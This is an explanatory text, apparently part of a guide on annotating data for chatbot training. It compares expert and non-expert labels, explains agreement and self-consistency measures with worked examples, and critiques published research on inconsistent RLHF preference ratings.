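Much of the case for cheap labels from non-experts comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They took 100 news headlines that six experts had scored for emotions such as anger and joy, and for how positive or negative they were overall. They then paid people on Mechanical Turk two dollars for ten more sets of scores, or 7,000 labels in total. They measured how closely each person's scores rose and fell with the experts'. The average correlation was 0.58 for a single expert and 0.43 for a single non-expert, where 1 would be a perfect match.

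When non-experts' labels were averaged, it took a mean of four non-experts to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten non-experts fell slightly short.

This worked because most people can recognise an angry headline, and their individual mistakes largely cancelled out. Averaging wouldn't correct a shared misconception like the one about cold remedies.

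Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, ran a similar comparison and added language models. They used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to be supportive. Three experts, a larger group of crowd annotators and three models answered questions about each conversation, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice. The 21 questions came from four questionnaires.

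The experts agreed with each other only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across questions, with a median of 0.55. The table uses weighted kappa, a related measure, to show how well each group matched the experts.

| Comparison | Median weighted kappa across 21 questions |
|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.58 |
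| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts | 0.60 |
| Crowd annotators with the experts | 0.33 |

The paper also gives the crowd figure as 0.20 in one place, but its question-by-question results produce 0.33. The top two rows don't show that the model was better than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's score and so easier to match.

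Crowd annotators gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings. One crowd annotator agreed, but three others saw validation, encouragement to say more or understanding. Averaging the crowd's ratings didn't make them as good as the experts', probably because so many of them were too high. Even after an hour of training, crowd annotators reached a kappa of only 0.51 with the experts on whether a response explored the other person's feelings, while the experts reached 0.74 to 0.84 with each other.

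The experts may not have been right about everything that matters, though. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings agreed with the recipients' more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the crowd's and the recipients' ratings. They may be right, but a developer who wants users to feel understood can't assume that experts are better judges of whether they do.

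### When experts hold rival standards

A study of psychiatrists found much weaker agreement, even though they had trained together on a detailed scoring guide. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) collected 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the guide and practising on examples. Each then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

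The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when annotators give identical scores and near 0 when their scores barely reflect real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists differed more over responses about suicide, where their scores were on average 0.60 points from the mean, than over those about ADHD, where the average was 0.46.

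Interviews after the scoring suggested why. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know those circumstances, C also wanted it to state its limits.

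The psychiatrists differed most over whether a chatbot respected the boundaries of its role. C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. A gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries, and C gave 163 of them a 2. Averaging those two scores would give a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

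Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would fix this, because the psychiatrists understood the task and disagreed about what a good response is. A stricter guideline could probably raise agreement on boundaries. If it required an explicit reminder, A could look for one as easily as C. But the project would then have chosen C's standard, and the higher agreement wouldn't show that C was right.

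Three psychiatrists are enough to show that certified experts with a shared guide can disagree consistently and for reasons they can explain. Each scored 360 responses, which leaves little doubt that these three applied different standards. The study can't show how common each standard is among psychiatrists, or whether a fourth would have agreed with A or applied a different standard again. All three trained in the United States. They gave their reasons after scoring, so some of the explanations may be tidier than the judgements were. Each psychiatrist scored each response only once, so their self-consistency is unknown. The study also had no non-expert group, so it can't show whether psychiatrists are better at this task than non-experts.

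Jafari and colleagues argue that C's views were coherent, partly on the grounds that C gave the highest scores for potential harm. They describe high scores on the harm scales as meaning more harm, but elsewhere they write that 5 was the best score on every scale. If 5 meant "best" on the harm scales too, C thought the responses were the least harmful, which would undermine this part of their argument.

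### Why physicians agree on some questions and not others

Physicians have agreed much better on other tasks, sometimes without joint training. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge whether models had answered exam-style medical questions correctly. All ten judged the same 200 questions, each with five answers, without discussing or calibrating their judgements. Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict about 84% of the time on average, and alpha was 0.60.

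The same physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of only 0.21. The people and questions were the same, so a lack of expertise can't easily explain the drop. When judging correctness, the physicians could see a reference answer and could abstain if they lacked the knowledge to decide. They had no reference for difficulty, which probably depends on what each physician studied and still remembers. Because they could see the reference answer, their agreement on correctness doesn't prove they all knew the medicine. A careful layperson might have judged some answers by comparing them with the reference, but the study didn't test laypeople.

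Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *CQA-EVAL* without supplying a reference answer. They hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians on each answer. The physicians' agreement beyond chance was 0.74 on whether an answer was correct, and it rose to about 0.9 when they judged individual sentences instead of whole answers. Agreement on whether the answer communicated the risks was only 0.24 for whole answers and between 0.27 and 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the team combined the ratings.

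Even physicians might disagree about the label for the cold-remedy response, because its problem is a missing warning. The response is right that the combination is common, and following the dose on each packet is normal advice. Physicians can check those statements against established medical knowledge, but to judge whether the response communicates the risks, they have to notice that the warning is missing and decide whether it matters enough to mention.

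Other judgements fall in between. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked whether choices in 50 clinical cases promoted a particular value, violated it or did neither. Pairs of physicians agreed 59% of the time, with an alpha of 0.53, although all eight had helped to write or approve the cases.

Non-experts do best when the answer is visible in the text. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* gives the example of a medical note stating that a skin condition developed "because of" an infection. Someone with no medical training can find the cause there, but the cold-remedy response contains no such phrase.

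### What annotators' expertise does to a trained model

Better labels are mainly useful to a developer if they produce a better model, which can be tested directly by training the same model on each set of labels. Snow and colleagues did this with a simple program that learned which words go with which emotions. In five of seven comparisons, a single set of non-expert labels produced a better program than one expert's labels. They suggested this was because each non-expert set usually combined the work of several people, which diluted each person's bias. However, all the programs predicted emotions poorly, so the result may not apply to a stronger model.

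For the brain-scan reports, the neuroradiologist's labels were clearly better than the neurologist's. Wood and colleagues trained one copy of a model on each person's labels and adjusted both copies to catch 90% of abnormal reports. The copy trained on the neurologist's labels wrongly flagged 10.5% of normal reports, compared with 2.3% for the other copy. Nearly all the neurologist's mistakes were abnormal reports marked as normal. A model trained on such labels gives many abnormal reports low scores, so it probably has to flag more reports overall to reach 90%.

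*Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* compares the effects of adding medical and non-medical annotators to a project that trains models to outline regions in images. With one medical annotator, adding a second improved one model's score by 9.2%, while adding three non-medical annotators improved it by 5.8%. With two medical annotators, adding a third improved the score by 6.9%, while adding two non-medical annotators improved it by 1.8%. A second type of model showed the same pattern. The comparison also involves full and simplified labels, so some of the gap may come from the kind of label rather than the annotators' knowledge.

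Labels that are closer to an expert's don't always produce a better model. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) describes a competition entry for finding abnormalities in knee scans. One version of the model was trained on labels extracted from written reports, and another on an equal mixture of those labels and a second model's predictions. The mixture was closer to the expert labels, scoring 0.927 against 0.892 for the report labels alone. But on the competition's final hidden test, the model trained on the mixture scored 0.872 and the one trained on report labels alone scored 0.877. The mixture brought no visible benefit, though the difference is too small to show that it did any harm.

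Many projects have a mixture of good and bad annotators and don't know which are which. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train the model and estimate each annotator's reliability at the same time. Their method treats each label as a blend of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β × P(label according to the model) + (1 − β)/K

Here K is the number of possible labels, and β is the annotator's estimated expertise, from 0 for someone who guesses to 1 for a perfect expert. Suppose there are two labels and the model gives a response a 90% probability of being unsafe. If an annotator with a β of 1 marks it safe, the formula gives that label a probability of 10%, and training pulls the model towards "safe" with a strength of 0.9. If the annotator's β is 0.2, the label has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8/2 = 42%, and the pull is only about 0.04.

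On three datasets with real annotators of uneven quality, this approach beat the best of the alternatives, which included majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The team had kept only the most and least accurate annotators, so the gain may be smaller on an ordinary project. The formula also assumes that bad labels are random guesses, so like Dawid and Skene's method, it could produce wrong results when most annotators share a misconception.

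All these results depend on who labelled the test items. Wood and colleagues tested both copies of their model on neuroradiologists' labels, which makes sense if neuroradiologists are the right judges of a report. On contested questions it is less clear whose labels to use. *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education* describes models trained to judge online comments, each using labels from annotators with a different level of education. Each model did best on test labels from its own group. On those labels the models scored above 0.9 out of 1, although annotators in the same group often disagreed, with alphas of 0.29 to 0.39. Part of those high scores came from the testing method, according to the study. Still, a developer who tested a model only on labels from its own group would see an excellent score and no sign that other people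 judge comments differently.

A model can learn the habits of individual annotators. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which a few annotators had written most of the questions or sentences. In two of the datasets, a model could often identify which of the most productive annotators had written an item. The team then tested models on items by annotators whose work was not in the training data. On a set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection of the same size. The new annotators might have written harder questions, so the team also tried moving some of a held-out annotator's items into the training data. Accuracy on that annotator's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points in two of the datasets, which suggests that the model had needed to learn that person's style. Accuracy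 changed little in the third dataset, which was the largest.

These annotators wrote text, which reveals more about a person than choosing a label such as "safe" does. But chatbot data can have the same risk when a small group of annotators writes many of the messages, as in Anthropic's early project. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test items, which is easy if every label has an annotator ID.

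### Deciding where to pay for experts

Expertise is most valuable when somebody can check the answer against a product leaflet, a laboratory result or some other source besides another expert's opinion. Before hiring experts for a whole project, a developer can have several experts and several non-experts label the same few hundred items, and look up the answers where possible.

| Result of the trial | What to do |
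|---|---|
| Experts and non-experts give the same labels, and the answers that can be checked support them | Use non-experts, with occasional expert checks |
| Experts agree with each other, and the checked answers support them over non-experts | Pay for experts |
| Experts agree with each other, but nobody can check the answers | Add experts with different training or backgrounds |
| Experts disagree, and the checked answers show who is right | Test each expert before hiring |
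| Experts disagree, and nobody can check the answers | Choose a standard, or keep each expert's label separate |

When nobody can check the answers, agreement among experts is weaker evidence that their labels are correct than it seems. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share a bias. If the experts disagree, a developer can train a separate model on each expert's labels and see whether the models treat the same cases differently. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) built such models from intensive-care data in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*.

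Anyone can check whether an applicant in the loan data is over 21, so the bank doesn't need an experienced officer for that. Judging whether an applicant has too much debt is harder. The bank will eventually learn from repayment records which approved borrowers could afford their loans, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Officers who refuse too many applicants could therefore agree with each other for years without discovering their mistake.

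The cold-remedy label combines two questions that the company could ask separately. The first is whether common cold-and-flu capsules contain paracetamol and how much is too much, which a pharmacist can look up. The second is how strongly a chatbot should warn a user when it doesn't know which capsules they have. Pharmacists may reasonably disagree about that, so the company will have to settle it in the guideline.

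## Measuring consistency between annotators and within one annotator

Once the chatbot company has decided how strongly a chatbot should warn its users, it will want to know whether annotators apply that decision in the same way. The simplest check is to have two people label the same items separately and calculate how often their labels match. This percentage, called raw agreement, is easy to understand, but it can be very high even when the annotators disagree about most of the items that matter.

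Suppose two annotators, Dora and Eli, label two batches of 100 responses. The ordinary batch contains few unsafe responses. For the risky batch, the company picked many responses it suspects are dangerous.

| | Ordinary batch | Risky batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both mark it unsafe | 2 | 46 |
| Only Dora marks it unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only Eli marks it unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |

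In the ordinary batch, Dora and Eli each marked six responses unsafe, but only two were the same. Eli therefore agreed with a third of Dora's "unsafe" labels. In the risky batch, Eli agreed with 46 out of 50.

Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure for two annotators, shows this difference because it corrects for chance:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if both annotators assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the ordinary batch, each annotator marks 94% of responses safe and 6% unsafe. By chance, both would choose "safe" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of responses and "unsafe" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, a total of 88.72%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. In the risky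 batch, each annotator uses each label 50% of the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

### Why fixed cut-offs mislead

Many projects judge kappa against a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, 0.29 is "fair" and 0.84 is "almost perfect". A manager who required at least 0.6 would accept the risky batch and reject the ordinary one, and might conclude that Dora and Eli had labelled the ordinary one carelessly.

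Yet the same two people could produce both results without any change in skill. Suppose each is right about 96% of the time, on safe and unsafe responses alike, and they make their mistakes independently. They would produce almost exactly these counts if the ordinary batch contained two unsafe responses and the risky batch contained 50. In the ordinary batch, each would usually catch both unsafe responses but would also wrongly flag about four of the 98 safe ones. The low kappa is a useful sign that most of the "unsafe" labels in that batch are wrong, but it is a poor way to compare these annotators with people who labelled a different mix of items.

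Kappa can be 0 even when annotators agree on almost every item. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was 0 because chance agreement was also 99.5%. If both had accepted all 200, kappa would have been undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

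The physicians who judged models' answers to exam questions provide a less extreme case. Philipp and colleagues found that pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and 82.9% of the answers from a larger one, Gemma 3 27B. But kappa was slightly lower for the small model (0.618) than for the larger one (0.656). Only about 14% of the small model's answers were correct, so physicians could often agree just by marking everything incorrect.

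Other coefficients correct for chance differently. PABAK, which Philipp and colleagues also report, is 2p_o − 1. It sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the mix of labels, so it gives 0.84 for both of Dora and Eli's batches. Gwet's AC1 uses a low value for chance agreement when one label dominates. It gives 0.91 for the ordinary batch and 0.84 for the risky one, which reverses kappa's ranking. A team could therefore pick whichever coefficient made its data look best. Publishing the four counts avoids this problem, because readers can calculate any coefficient from them and see how often annotators agreed on the rare label.

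### More annotators and numerical scores

Kappa needs two people who labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each of them labelled only some of the items. It compares disagreement rather than agreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole set. In the ordinary batch, D_o is 8%. The set contains 188 "safe" and 12 "unsafe" labels, so D_e is about 11.3%. Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, which is 1 − 0.08/0.113, or 0.29, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

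Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. When physicians rated questions as easy, medium or hard, Philipp and colleagues coded the ratings as 0, 1 and 2 and squared the differences. A disagreement between easy and hard therefore counted four times as much as one between easy and medium. This weighting is reasonable, but researchers have to choose it, and a different choice would give a different alpha for the same ratings.

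For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. One common version is

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between annotators + leftover variance)

Suppose Dora gives three responses scores of 1, 2 and 3, and Eli gives them 2, 3 and 4. Eli always scores one point higher, so the ordinary correlation between their scores is 1 even though they never give the same score. The variance between items is 1, the variance between annotators is 0.5 and there is no residual variance, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Some versions of the ICC ignore a constant gap between annotators, so a report should state which version it used.

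The ICC also depends on the mix of items. If all the responses are about equally good, the variance between items is small and the ICC will be low even when annotators' scores are close. A low ICC like the psychiatrists' can mean that the annotators differ, that the responses are similar in quality, or both.

| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any set of categories, as a first look | Can be high just because one label dominates |
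| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, categories, same items | Falls when one label is rare |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several annotators, missing labels, categories or scores | Depends on how the team weighs disagreements |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Falls when items are similar in quality |

A single agreement figure for a whole team can hide one person who labels differently from everyone else. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators had 62% exact agreement on whether stigma was present. In the next round, which included a new annotator, it fell to 39%. The pairwise figures pointed to the newcomer, whose AC1 with the two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. This doesn't prove that the newcomer was wrong,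 but it gives the project manager a reason to ask them why they found stigma more often.

### High agreement without accuracy

Annotators who share a misconception can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Anything that steers annotators towards the same answers, including an AI tool, can raise agreement without improving accuracy. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people marked where unusual events began and ended in videos. Those who started from an AI's suggestions agreed with each other more than those who started without any, with a score of 0.67 compared with 0.62, but their labels were no closer to the consensus of all the annotators. That consensus may be wrong, so the comparison can't establish whether the suggestions improved accuracy.

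Averages over many people can also look more solid than the judgements behind them. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about adverts in chatbot responses, split the data at random into halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the adverts carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. These figures show that a similar group would probably produce similar averages. They don't show that individuals agree. If the reliability of one annotator is r, the reliability of an average over k annotators is

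kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Even if a single annotator's reliability is poor, with an r of 0.3, the average of 100 annotators' labels has a reliability of 0.98. A company that collects only one label per item still gets the reliability of a single annotator.

### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Agreement between annotators does not show whether one annotator would give the same answer a week later. Measuring this self-consistency requires giving the annotator the same item twice. Most projects would rather spend the money on a new item, so most datasets contain no information about how consistent each annotator is.

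The few projects that have measured self-consistency got very different results. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which repeat set phrases. When a phrase recurred weeks or months later, the expert gave its words the same part of speech 99.3% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper limit, since familiar phrases are the easiest to label consistently, and notes that a second expert might have applied the scheme differently.

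Preferences are much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot responses, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. By the formula for two annotators with independent errors, a person with a settled preference who recorded it correctly 80% of the time would be roughly this consistent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The 95% interval runs from about 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the comparisons came from ten people. Choices of "slightly better" were the least stable, so the team tested its models only on pairs where someone had chosen "much better".

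An annotator who changes an answer may have learned from the work rather than made a mistake. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a long stretch of similar work. The average alpha between a person's own two sets of labels was 0.442, while alpha between different people was about 0.32. Experts were more self-consistent than non-experts (0.514 compared with 0.394). According to the paper, however, perfect self-consistency would have meant that nobody had learned anything. To tell learning from carelessness, a project would need gold labels or other evidence that the later answers were better.

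Annotators can agree with each other more than with their own earlier answers. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. They may have developed a shared understanding of the task. However, the 250 texts included many on which they had strongly disagreed the first time. Some of those first scores were probably flukes, so the second scores would have been closer even if the annotators had learned nothing.

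### Similar items with very different ratings

Some datasets contain repeated items by accident. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched for such repeats in two datasets of human ratings. They argue that developers have put great effort into combining annotators' preferences without first checking that those preferences exist. Psychologists and political scientists have long known that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Converse (1964) found that on several political issues, people's earlier answers were only weakly related to their later ones. Other research shows that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so changing a question's wording can change the answer.

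Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently individual people rated similar items in two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses in conversations. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues used software that turns text into numbers to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), compared with 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

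Both percentages probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The PRISM search allowed the responses to differ, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the annotator rated two different responses, almost always to the same prompt, and might well have had a good reason to prefer one.

The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, which up to 100 people rated. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. An annotator who rated that prompt much higher would have added to the 35.7%, although the paper's analysis treats such a difference as correct. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29.2% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. These are better estimates, but they rely on only three pairs and on one researcher's judgement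 that the prompts meant the same thing.

In the most striking of these pairs, both prompts ask for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One mentions overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, while the other mentions manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a reaction to surface wording. But the group also rated the first prompt higher on average (79.6 versus 64.7), so many people may have seen a real difference. Li and colleagues had used a language model to write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. If the reactor prompts came from the same starting prompt, the model was supposed to make one more harmful than the other.

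A pair about looking for weaknesses in an app is better evidence. Its two items had almost the same average rating, at 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. Individual annotators' ratings differed widely in both directions, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

### The 44 identical repeats

The clearest cases in PRISM are the 44 pairs of ratings in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The ratings in each pair differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each pair and sorted it by the most likely cause of the difference.

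| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from the same person |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Misread item or misunderstood scale | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political opinion got 63 and 85 |

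These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how common they are. The search kept only pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so the table leaves out everyone who rated an identical item the same both times. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the three ratings of the greeting could account for three of the 44 pairs.

The causes are also less certain than they appear in the table, because nobody asked the annotators why their ratings had changed. Ghafouri and colleagues classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they decided that nobody could have one about a greeting. All 18 cases with generic content therefore ended up under "no real preference". They present this pattern as support for their categories, but it follows largely from how they defined them. Another possible explanation is that the same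 words followed different messages, since the ratings come from whole conversations. "You're welcome!" might deserve 100 after good advice and 50 after bad advice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that different mental processes can produce the same ratings.

### Whether consistent annotators are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at whether inconsistency could change a dataset's overall verdicts. PluriHarms contains very few equivalent prompts, so they needed another measure. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

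inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's. The correlation between a person's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to give more permissive ratings, so their inconsistency doesn't cancel out as random error would.

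This ratio doesn't measure whether an annotator would give the same answer twice. Prompts on one theme can range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. The top of the scale causes another problem. In an invented example with ten prompts, a strict annotator starts 60 points above a lenient one, but both put the prompts in the same order and would repeat every rating exactly.

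| | Five milder prompts | Five prompts about crime | Ratio for crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.04 |
| Lenient annotator | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.37 |

The strict annotator looks far more consistent only because most of their crime ratings are capped at 100. Dividing by the person's usual variance doesn't remove the effect. For a theme of mild prompts, the bottom of the scale would make the lenient annotator look more consistent instead, so the net effect on the real correlation depends on the mix of themes. Until somebody checks this, the link between consistency and severity could be partly or wholly a product of the scale.

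The paper's best-known figure is that leaving out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above a threshold of 50. The counts in their appendix are hard to match with the 18.6% figure. The verdict flipped on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both filters, or the calculation may have left out some prompts. The flips don't show which verdict was better, and some were inevitable. If one half of the annotators is 13 points stricter, prompts with an average near 50 will cross that threshold when only that half votes.

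The team also tested whether annotators' age, sex, education, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics predicted their inconsistency. These explained little or nothing. The PluriHarms analysis included 97 annotators, so it could have missed small effects, but simple screening by background looks pointless. This result shares a weakness with the others, because the team tried to predict the ratio rather than how often people changed their answers to identical items.

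### Objections and replies

Annotators may have been inconsistent because they weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently. This reply is partly convincing for PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues had already excluded eight people who failed any of three hidden checks, and the remaining 100 gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7. But three checks can't rule out lapses among 150 prompts, especially since annotators had answered 60 survey questions first. The PRISM paper attributes some of the misread responses to annotators not reading them properly.

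Another objection is that better statistics could solve the problem, because a reward model could include a separate noise level for each annotator or item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that they would treat different problems as the same. If someone has no preference about a greeting, the label should be thrown out. If someone's answer depends on the wording, the label still contains some information, and the company should improve the question. They add that standard noise models handle errors that lean towards permissive ratings badly. The first argument is sound whatever one makes of the inconsistency ratio, but the second is only as strong as that ratio.

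Ghafouri and colleagues say that they don't know how common these problems are in other datasets, and that nobody has yet tested whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

### Tired or distressed annotators

An annotator's answers might also change with their state of mind. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who work under sustained strain may start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many annotators face the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and a majority vote wouldn't remove the shift.

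Their model calculates the overall shift in preference by multiplying the share of labels given under strain by how much strain changes annotators' choices. If strain affects 20% of labels and makes those annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall preference for it rises by three points. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, and the gap between the reward model's two scores grows from 0 to about 0.12. This gap is small for one pair, but it could matter if it recurred across thousands of conversations about distress.

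Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If annotators work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of independent annotators is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, but doesn't make it larger.

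All these numbers are illustrative. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material. Nobody has shown that annotators who compare chatbot responses experience the same strain or that it changes their choices, and nobody has shown how closely their judgements are correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge these gaps and make five testable predictions. One is that annotators increasingly prefer responses that validate the user as they see more distressing content. Only a company with records for each annotator could test this. Stable preferences over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and guideline, would count against the idea.

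*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found a kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators had labelled within a minute of each other, and lower kappas as the gap between their labels grew. The paper suggests that academic pressure led annotators to spread out their later work. But timestamps alone may not show the cause, and people who label the same tweet within a minute may be sitting together or copying. An auditor should rule that out before treating a kappa of 0.98 as a sign of quality.

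### How many repeats and shared items to buy

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a cheap test in which 5–8% of each annotator's items are repeats. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels, or 100 per annotator, and costs another $250. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is too few to judge an individual, just as 20 items are too few to test an individual's accuracy. An annotator who gives the same answer on 80 of 100 repeated items has a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%, which is precise enough to identify serious problems.

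Their cheap test gives each item to only one annotator, so it can't measure agreement between annotators. To measure it, Philipp and colleagues had all ten physicians judge the same 200 questions and divided the remaining questions among them. The chatbot company could combine the two methods.

| What to buy | Extra labels | Extra cost | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five annotators label the same 200 items | 800 | $400 | Agreement for every pair of annotators, and anyone who stands apart |
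| Each annotator labels 100 of those items again | 500 | $250 | Self-consistency on the same items |

The total is $650, or 13% of the original budget. If two annotators agree on 85% of the 200 shared items, the confidence interval runs from about 79% to 89%. If 2% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 200 would contain only about four unsafe ones, so the company should add more items that it suspects are unsafe. It should then report the results for safe and unsafe items separately, because kappa for this mix won't apply to the whole dataset.

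Annotators should do the repeats on a different day, without seeing their earlier answers. For preference pairs, the company can also reverse the order of the responses, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did, to catch people who favour whichever response comes first. Asking annotators to confirm their old answers would be cheaper but less informative, since people can fail to notice when someone has swapped their recorded preference.

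| Self-consistency | Agreement with others | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Annotators share a stable standard | Check it against gold labels |
| High | Low | Annotators apply different standards | Compare their readings of the guideline |
| Low | Low | Items are unclear, or annotators are guessing | Check whether the changes cluster on certain items or people |
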